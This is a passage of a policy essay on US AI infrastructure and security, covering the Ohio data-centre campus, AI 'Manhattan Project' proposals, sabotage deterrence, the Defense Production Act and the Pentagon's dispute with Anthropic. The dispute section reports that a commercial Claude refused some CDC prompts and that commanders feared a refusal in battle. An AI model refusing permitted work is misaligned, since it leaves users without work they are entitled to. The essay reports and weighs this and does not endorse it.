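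Many residents worry most about their electricity bills. Utilities normally spread the cost of new lines across all their customers, so households can end up paying for an upgrade that mainly serves one data centre. OpenAI says that SB Energy will pay the full cost of the upgrades and lines for the Pike County campus. The Energy Department added that the project would pay for its power plants and lines whether or not it used them, and would cut its demand or support the grid in emergencies.

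These promises would deal with much of the problem if regulators write them into the campus's electricity rates. But a large new customer can also raise the price of electricity itself, which the promises don't cover. The first 800 megawatts will come mainly from the existing grid, before most of the new gas plants could be ready. If regional supply is tight by 2028, other customers could pay more even though SB Energy has paid for every new line. The gas plants might lower prices later, as the department predicts, but only if someone finances them and they produce more than the campus uses.

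OpenAI has a fairly good answer to concerns about water. The campus will recirculate its cooling water instead of evaporating it in towers, and OpenAI expects the data centres' ongoing water use to be similar to that of an office building with the same number of workers. That estimate excludes the power plants. SB Energy acknowledges that first filling the system will take a significant amount of water. OpenAI has promised to publish the expected figures once the design is final.

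Concerns about air pollution are harder to answer. Oil & Gas Watch, a project of an environmental group, estimates that the first plant could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, as much as 1.9 million cars and trucks, and nearly 2,400 tons of pollutants such as those that form smog and soot. If the later plants emitted as much per gigawatt, all 9.2 gigawatts would emit 45 to 50 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The county already has the ninth-highest cancer rate in Ohio, which helps explain why people who live beside a contaminated nuclear site are wary of another large industrial project, though it isn't evidence of what the new plants would do. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reported that analysts saw more pitfalls than promise in the plan.

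Pike County (2026) published proposed terms in November under which SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion to the county, its schools and other local bodies in return for a 15-year property tax exemption on every data-centre building. Of the $1.5 billion, $120 million would arrive by September 2029 whether or not any building was running. The rest depends on SB Energy building all 17, each of which would bring in about $5.4 million a year.

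These sums are large for a rural county but small compared with the cost of the project. By Epoch AI's estimate, 8 gigawatts of computing equipment would cost about $68 billion a year to own and run. The annual payments for all 17 buildings would total $92 million, less than 0.2 per cent of that. The county also expects about 2,500 permanent jobs with an average salary of around $110,000.

The move to private land has weakened one of the better arguments for the project. Forster points out that the old plant had used huge amounts of power and water for decades, so a data centre there would not have changed the area much. Building on the surrounding farmland will change it substantially.

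### Mobilisation, or deregulation with public land?

An earlier project on the same site is a good example of real mobilisation. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission chose the site for an enrichment plant because of its power and water. The government paid for the plant, owned it and decided what it would make. To supply it with electricity, private utilities formed a company that built two coal-fired power stations with a combined capacity of more than 2 gigawatts. Both were running by 1956.

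In 2026 the companies are making nearly all the decisions. SB Energy chose the size of the campus, found the tenant and moved most of the buildings across the fence. OpenAI will decide which models to train there, and can end its leases if SB Energy misses certain deadlines. The government has not ordered anyone to build anything. It could try to use its compulsory powers to move the project's turbines to the front of the queue, but neither the department's release nor its fact sheet mentions doing so.

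The exception is the gas plants, which SB Energy expects a SoftBank affiliate to run for an entity owned jointly by the Commerce Department and a subsidiary of a Japanese state bank. This would resemble the arrangement in the Second World War, when the federal Defense Plant Corporation owned factories that private companies operated. If the deal goes ahead, the American government would own part of the power supply for one of the world's largest AI sites, but it would own no part of OpenAI and have no say over its models.

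Without that deal, the federal contribution looks much more like deregulation with some public land. A faster permit or an existing power line can save a developer a year or more. But federal help doesn't address the shortages of turbines and transmission, which are the most likely to delay the campus, and the companies could have built on the neighbouring farms without leasing any federal land.

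The government also missed a chance to link its help with power to security. The terms it published in March cover electricity prices, clean-up, jobs and payments to the community, but do not require the tenant to protect its models from theft. As landlord, the government could have set that condition without the new law a regulator would need. The Energy Department could still ask for radio shielding in any building on its own land, but SB Energy now plans to put most of the buildings elsewhere.

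## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

The government's part in the Ohio campus is small compared with what one of its advisory bodies proposed in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), whose members are appointed by the party leaders in Congress, reports every year on the security effects of trade with China. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members voted for the report.

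### What the commission asked for

Under the recommendation, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the government's highest priority for orders from industry, which suppliers must fill before any others. If the rating covered gas turbines, it could help a data centre in a six-year queue more than access to federal land would.

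The commission didn't say how much the programme should cost or who would own the results. Tong reports in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that it offered no specific investment strategy. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, suggested faster permits for data centres as an example of what a partnership with industry could achieve. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The proposal could therefore mean anything from buying services to running a joint venture.

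The commission's main reason was that some technologies give a lasting advantage to whoever gets them first, and that a Chinese lead in them would tip the balance of power. It thought that the United States was ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, but that China was advancing quickly.

Helberg went further and told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's report gives almost no evidence for this. It runs to nearly 800 pages but mentions AGI only a few times, always in connection with the recommendation to pursue it. Its definition of AGI is also muddled. It covers systems "as good as" people but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so officials running the project could disagree about whether they had finished.

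Chan, the Brookings researcher, later told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He thought they wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, as well as in the military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing a race began with China's 2017 AI plan, and argues that talk of a race has crowded out useful policy and made cooperation harder.

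Kuiken's case doesn't depend on knowing China's intentions. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on intelligence agencies for a warning. DeepSeek's release of R1 two months after the report surprised many Americans. It showed what a Chinese company could do, but gave little evidence about whether the Chinese state had an AGI programme. The possibility of surprise is a good reason to watch China closely, but it isn't enough to justify a crash programme, because almost any rival could make surprising progress in almost any technology.

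Congress has not created the programme, and the commission has moved on to other subjects. In 2025 it urged Congress to fund a large quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Randall Schriver and Kuiken, who had both defended the AGI proposal to Axios, were chair and vice chair when the commission published the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November. A summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes two AI recommendations and doesn't mention an AGI programme. One recommendation would require independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models before sensitive American uses. The other would make exporters of advanced AI chips prove that sales to China don't take manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

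### Gladstone's plan and its warnings

The commission said little about how to run such a project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year studying that question and published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, laboratory researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers, and toured data centres with former special forces soldiers to look for weaknesses.

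Gladstone claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told the firm that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

No public case confirms these thefts. Gladstone's sources may know of incidents that the companies have kept quiet, but the sources are anonymous, the firm has blacked out parts of its report, and it doesn't explain how it got from their accounts to near certainty about every laboratory. People worried about security are also more likely to talk to investigators who have already published warnings about it. The interviews are good evidence that some staff thought their employers' security was poor, but much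 weaker evidence of what China has taken.

The warnings about suppliers are easier to check. American data centres use important components made in China, some of which an attacker could use for spying or sabotage. Taiwan makes most of their AI chips. Moving this production somewhere safer would take years, so a government that built quickly from existing parts might install compromised equipment in its most sensitive buildings. State ownership would not solve this, though a government could pay for new suppliers that no single company would finance.

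Gladstone also worries about staff, because Chinese intelligence is known to exploit family and financial ties to China, including those of American citizens. These ties would add to the vetting problem that the designers of SL5 already face, though having them doesn't make someone a spy.

Gladstone describes a scenario that is worse than simple theft:

1. An American laboratory gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
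2. China steals what it needs to reproduce the work.
3. It then sabotages the laboratory in ways that look like ordinary technical trouble.
4. Chinese companies finish the job.

In this scenario, the American lead helps China, and the laboratory may not find out until it is too late. This would require China to understand what it has stolen, have enough chips to use it, and damage the original project without anyone noticing. Each of these is possible, but all three would have to happen.

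Gladstone thought the laboratories had not done more on security because most executives underestimated foreign espionage. A former OpenAI researcher guessed instead that OpenAI's executives understood the danger but accepted it, because strict security would put them behind their competitors while the government would hardly punish them for a breach. If the researcher is right, warning the companies will not help much, and the government would do better to require strict security.

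Gladstone's report is more cautious about the project than its title suggests. It recommends measures that the government could take without starting a project, and says that if nobody can control superintelligence, this should weigh heavily in national strategy. But it also recommends that any project include operations to disrupt rival projects abroad. In April 2025, Gladstone thought the United States might need to start building a secure gigawatt data centre within months, but the SL5 Task Force did not publish the first draft of its security standard until March 2026.

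### What the wartime project was

The original Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army took charge in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. The government owned the main sites, including uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, reactors at Hanford in Washington State and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

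Private organisations did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Kuiken was partly right when he told Axios that the project consisted of contracts with industry. But these contractors worked in government buildings on a product that only the government could own or use, whereas an AI company with a federal contract may keep its model and sell it to other customers.

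The Manhattan Project also had first claim on scarce materials through an AAA priority rating, which resembles the DX rating the commission wanted. The government forced families off their land to clear the project's sites.

Secrecy in the Manhattan Project went much further than at any AI laboratory. Most of the workforce, which peaked at over 100,000 people, did not know what they were making. Army censors read the mail at Los Alamos. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Groves wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. But Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted that scientists there discuss their problems freely because he thought they would solve them faster.

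Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the next year. British security officers had old information that he was a communist but had cleared him, and the Americans relied on their clearance. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, each passed on secrets independently. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two.

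The Manhattan Project's record weakens the case for an AI version intended mainly to provide security. The government had guards, censors, wartime laws and complete control of the sites, yet three approved insiders at one laboratory, all of whom had joined for legitimate reasons, still leaked its most important design. A similar project for AI might still stop many less capable thieves.

Even with the information Klaus Fuchs leaked, the Soviet Union needed years to find uranium and build its own reactors. Someone who stole a training method would also have work left to do, but stolen model weights are more like a finished bomb, so a leak on that scale could do its damage much faster.

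### What the same share of GDP would buy

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year, according to Berg and Ho's analysis for Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025). NASA spent about 0.8 per cent at the peak of the Apollo programme. American GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion, so the same shares would be about $130 billion and $260 billion a year.

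| Spending | Share of American GDP | Amount at 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| Big cloud companies' capital spending, 2026 | About 1.9% | Over $600 billion |

The cloud companies are spending nearly five times what a new Manhattan Project would cost at its peak. Some of that money is spent abroad or on things other than AI, but even half of it would be more than twice the wartime share. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) pointed out that private companies, unlike the atomic scientists of the 1940s, owned the know-how and were paying for the race themselves. During the war, only the government would pay for the bomb. A government that offered $128 billion a year for AI now would be a large customer but not the main source of money.

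Putting everyone's chips under one organisation would make the bigger difference. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring its growth forward by about a year.

They also asked how large a training run a national project could manage by the end of 2027. Their first method starts with money:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware.
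2. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second at first, and 30 per cent more each year.
3. The chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.
4. Lower-precision arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. This assumes a budget equal to Apollo's share of GDP. With the Manhattan Project's share, a project could perform half as many, about 6 × 10²⁸.

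In their second method, Berg and Ho extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and assume the project gets nearly all the American chips suitable for training, or 27 million H100-equivalents. These chips would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days under the same assumptions, which is their headline figure. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025.

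The project's 27 million H100-equivalents now looks like a modest number, since the world already had about 44 million by July 2026 and the United States has most of the largest sites. Power is a bigger problem. Berg and Ho estimated that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants then planned for 2027. They seem to have reduced the power in proportion to the chips' 40 per cent utilisation, although a chip that is waiting for data still draws a good deal of electricity. Colossus 2 draws about 640 watts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate the cluster would need 17 gigawatts, about twice what the Ohio campus is due to supply to its computers in 2032, though the chips of 2027 should be more efficient.

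Berg and Ho suggest that the government could give priority to the project's turbine orders or take electricity from existing power stations nearby. It could also spread the training over several sites, if engineers found a way to do so. None of this would remove the need for preparatory experiments, which have to happen in sequence and take time however many chips a project has. Berg and Ho mention that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it could also cut off the project's supply of chips.

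Nobody has shown that a laboratory would benefit enough from a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations to justify it. That is 2,000 times the 10²⁶ operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. A project with that much computing power might do better to use most of it for experiments and automated researchers. Several laboratories already do this in parallel, and it is not obvious that one organisation would choose better experiments than they do.

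### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department, which grew out of the wartime project and still owns Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, leads the mission. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" that February.

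The Genesis Mission's purpose is to speed up science. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines its supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents that can plan and run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) said the aim was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

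This has little in common with what the commission proposed.

| | Wartime project | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI | Faster scientific research |
| Main facilities | Owned by the government | Not specified | Federal laboratories and partners' own computers |
| Money | About $2 billion during the war | New multiyear contracts | Whatever Congress makes available |
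| Priority over other customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private companies | Contractors under army control | Contractors | Voluntary partners |

The order does not mention AGI, provides no money of its own, and does not call for the frontier laboratories to merge, share their model weights or let the government direct their research. It does require strict vetting and cybersecurity for anyone who uses the federal platform. These rules protect the government's data and whatever partners build on it, but they don't cover an AI company's own offices or data centres, where the work that worries Gladstone takes place.

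An opinion article in the South China Morning Post called the comparison with the 1940s misleading because the government had gone from owner to "mere tenant". That is fair for frontier AI, where the government rents models and cloud computing from companies. It is less fair to the Genesis Mission, because the Energy Department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and scientific data that no company has. The mission makes sense as a way to use these, but it is not a project to build AGI. Supporters of such a project can't count the mission as a first step unless a later order gives it a very different task.

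### Where the nuclear comparison goes wrong

The name "Manhattan Project" also brings assumptions about what kind of technology AI is. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons examines some of these, starting with command. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the effects would be direct and almost immediate. The head of an AI company can also make a momentous decision alone, by releasing a model to the public, which nobody does with a nuclear weapon. But the harm from a model comes later and through other people. Some users might use it to attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon, while millions of others do ordinary work with it.

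An AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project would handle some of the dangers badly. Its command system would be designed to control one decision by one government, but much of the danger from AI depends on who has access to a model and what they do with it. Managing that danger requires testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. A secret project that never released its model would avoid this problem, but its competitors might continue to sell theirs.

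The comparison holds better for concentrated power, which Gibbons sees as a danger in both cases. Gladstone wants a chain of command like the nuclear one to ensure that no single person can use superintelligence unchecked. But in the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. These would be better starting points for AI than the current American system.

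Gibbons wants to give the American government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race makes that harder. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, the nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) likewise argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Tooze (2026) objects to using historical comparisons at all. Tooze thinks people tend to choose stories with reassuring endings. The Manhattan Project is such a story, since its scientists produced a working bomb within about three years and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People who lived through the Cuban missile crisis had less reason to be confident of that outcome, but someone who begins with the story today may assume that an AI project would also succeed and that the world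 would manage the consequences.

### The trap in a declared race

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, warns that a bid for a decisive military advantage gives a rival reason to attack first. The warning applies directly to the commission's proposal, which publicly announced the aim of winning a technology that would tip the balance of power. Chinese officials who believed this would have to consider what they were prepared to do to prevent it.

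Supporters of a project can answer the objection that China would attack it by making a weaker claim about superintelligence, which might bring large economic and military benefits but leave China's nuclear deterrent intact. China would then have much less reason to attack. But the United States could also survive coming second, so supporters would have a case for ordinary competition rather than a wartime programme.

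Proponents could also argue that the advantage would be decisive but that China would not notice in time. This argument might work for a small, secret effort, but it doesn't fit a programme that begins with a public vote in Congress and needs several gigawatts of electricity.

Kuiken answered worries about losing control of AGI by saying that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He was comparing only two possible winners, but Katzke and Futerman also worry about a race in which neither government can control what it has built. Kuiken accepted that there were risks along the way and said the country would have to confront them. The commission's recommendation includes no safety condition, such as a test the project would have to pass before continuing.

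The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is still that China might race anyway. Judging how likely this is requires evidence about Chinese intentions, which the commission failed to provide.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, develops the idea of a rival's attack into a theory of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it could succeed, and that leading states, knowing this, should hold back from such bids. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

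Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think a huge secret facility would be impossible to hide and would provoke the attacks it was meant to survive. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then quietly corrupt training runs, launch cyberattacks against power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres.

A simple calculation shows what the theory depends on. A state gains from sabotage if

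(reduction in the chance of the rival's success) × (loss if the rival succeeds) > (cost of the sabotage, including retaliation).

Suppose Chinese leaders believe that an American project has a 40 per cent chance of success, and that they would lose 100 if it succeeded and 20 by attacking it. An attack that cut the chance of success to 10 per cent would reduce their expected loss by 30, so it would be worthwhile. If an attack only delayed the project by a few months and cut the chance to 35 per cent, it would reduce their expected loss by 5, which is less than they would lose by attacking. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why fear of a rival's project is not enough to make an attack worthwhile unless the attack would also do lasting damage.

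Bombing a large data centre would destroy tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment, but it might not stop a laboratory's work for long. The laboratory could keep copies of its weights elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to train the next model. Leading laboratories also use many sites, so an attacker would have to hit several of them repeatedly.

The attacker also has to know when to act. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers. Satellites can detect a gigawatt site but not a better algorithm. Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs has since added to the difficulty, because it suggests that a frontier model may not need a giant cluster. A state might watch the largest clusters and miss the project that mattered, or it might mistake a commercial data centre for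 a bid to dominate the world. If automated researchers made progress very fast, the state might have only weeks to decide.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after a visible attack, whereas a state has to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, based on a judgement about research that even the researchers may not understand very well. An open attack on American soil would also risk nuclear war, so China might not carry out the threat. A threat of secret sabotage is more believable, but it can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it.

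These objections make MAIM an unreliable way to keep the peace, but they don't make sabotage unlikely. A frightened government might attack even if the attack would achieve little, and Gladstone's advice to disrupt foreign projects shows that some Americans are already considering sabotage.

### Guarding data centres against sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction, a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. If the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is right, a data centre that no rival could sabotage would be dangerous for a similar reason. Its owner could bid for dominance, and a rival might attack the data centre before it was finished.

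This seems to count against the SL5 standard. One possible answer is to prevent theft but tolerate some exposure to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want better protection for model weights, since terrorists could misuse a stolen model and the threat of sabotage wouldn't deter them. But protection against theft is hard to separate from protection against sabotage, because isolated networks, vetted staff, tested software and locked racks all protect the weights from both copying and corruption.

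Defences against theft are easier to separate from defences against sabotage when the attack is physical. Radio shielding and limits on outgoing data help prevent theft but do nothing to stop a missile, while air defences do little to prevent theft. A government that took MAIM seriously could therefore install the shielding and data limits without the air defences. It could also build large data centres far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

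A government that rejected MAIM would want as much protection as it could get, including spare capacity at other sites. The SL5 draft's single-facility rule for enclaves would make that spare capacity difficult to arrange. A national project that put most of the country's AI chips at one enormous site would make them easier to protect from theft, but also easier to destroy, than if they were spread across several smaller sites.

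Much of what such a site depends on would also lie outside its fence. An attacker who can't get into the building might damage a gas pipeline, a transmission line or a factory that makes replacement transformers. A company can install backup generators and store spare parts, but it can't patrol hundreds of miles of pipeline or run air defences. The government would have to do both, even if it neither owned the laboratory nor had a contract with it.

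## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the main American law for directing private industry towards national defence. The government would use it if it wanted an AI project to get its turbines ahead of other buyers. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it in a new way, to make Anthropic drop its limits on what the military could do with its models.

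### What a president can order

Three parts of the act are still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). They give the president five main powers.

| Power | What a president can do | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Make a company accept a defence order and fill it before others | Get turbines or chips for a national project sooner |
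| Allocation (Title I) | Decide who gets scarce materials, services or facilities | Reserve computing power for the military |
| Loans and purchases (Title III) | Lend, guarantee loans, subsidise or promise to buy | Pay for a new transformer factory |
| Information demands (Title VII) | Require companies to answer questions about their business | Ask laboratories how they protect model weights |
| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | Let competitors plan together, with some protection from antitrust law | Let laboratories adopt the same security rules at the same time |

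The priority power is broad because a president only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. But to control how the civilian market distributes a material, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so a president couldn't use it to draft researchers into a government AI project.

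The Defense Production Act does not let a president take over a company. The original version included a power to seize property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

Title III has usually involved small sums by AI standards. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. The promised gas plants in Ohio would cost more than 200 times as much. The sums may grow, since the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion under the act for 2027.

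The act's voluntary agreements have had less attention than its priority orders, but they fit Aschenbrenner's collective-action problem better because an agreement could let the laboratories all tighten security together without a government order. The president first has to find that conditions may threaten national defence. Trump made such a finding about defence capacity and supply chains on 11 June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

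Most of the act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The previous expiry date was 30 September, but a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September extended it (Congressional Record, 2026). The power to make voluntary agreements would survive a lapse because it is one of the few provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

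A House bill would renew the act until September 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This may not limit presidents much, since they can declare a national emergency themselves. The bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the act's power to collect information to require companies to tell the government about any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests, who held the weights and how they protected them. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to report.

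The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The duty was a mild form of compulsion. It didn't stop a company from building or selling anything, and it could have replaced outsiders' guesses about laboratories' security with the companies' own accounts. But its main threshold would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, although the order would still have covered the largest clusters.

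Critics of the order thought Biden was stretching a law about production to supervise a technology. Hegseth's threat stretched it further, because Biden had only required companies to describe their models. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, found it ironic that an administration that had promised to deregulate AI had attempted what was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

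### Two limits on Claude

The fullest public account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It describes a good relationship before the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

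Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department asked the model to do.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the department asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put similar language in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

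The department argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that officials answerable to the president should make military decisions within it. In its view, a supplier that set its own conditions would have an unelected veto over those decisions. The department had also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its objection was therefore to Anthropic, rather than the government, deciding how the military could use Claude.

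The Pentagon also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In a conversation with another supplier, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that its commercial version of Claude refused some prompts, and a commander might reasonably fear a similar refusal during a battle. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of something the military depends on shouldn't keep control over its lawful uses.

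Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models fail. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a test because existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to the operation its executive had asked about, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

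The department has the better argument about command, since few people would want a missile's maker to choose its targets, but Anthropic's is stronger on reliability, because a manufacturer may know of defects that a customer hasn't discovered. The two sides could have stopped working together without either conceding the other's point, but the dispute ended up in court because the department did much more than change suppliers.

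### From one threat to another

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the act against American companies would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind it. Seven weeks later, a House committee still approved the renewal bill by 41 votes to none, though the bill set new limits on priority orders.

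Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, though departments that relied on it had up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation. By then the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the act, according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

The district court saw a contradiction between the two threats, because invoking the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The department could answer that a supplier may be both, and that dependence on a company is most worrying when you don't trust it. That is an argument for replacing the supplier gradually, but it doesn't explain why Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

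Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell to the military, and Anthropic gets its computing power from companies like these. Taken literally, the ban could have cut the laboratory off from the chips it trains on. The court later ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban, but the threat showed how exposed a laboratory is when a few contractors own its data centres.

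### Two courts, two answers

The department made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. This produced two cases.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
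| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Appeal | Government appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael. He had warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company can't access, change or switch off a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the department could choose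 its own suppliers.

The appeals court deferred more to the department. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, MeriTalk reported. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

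The wording of the laws helps explain the difference. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law refers to "any person", so the department had less need to show that Anthropic was hostile.

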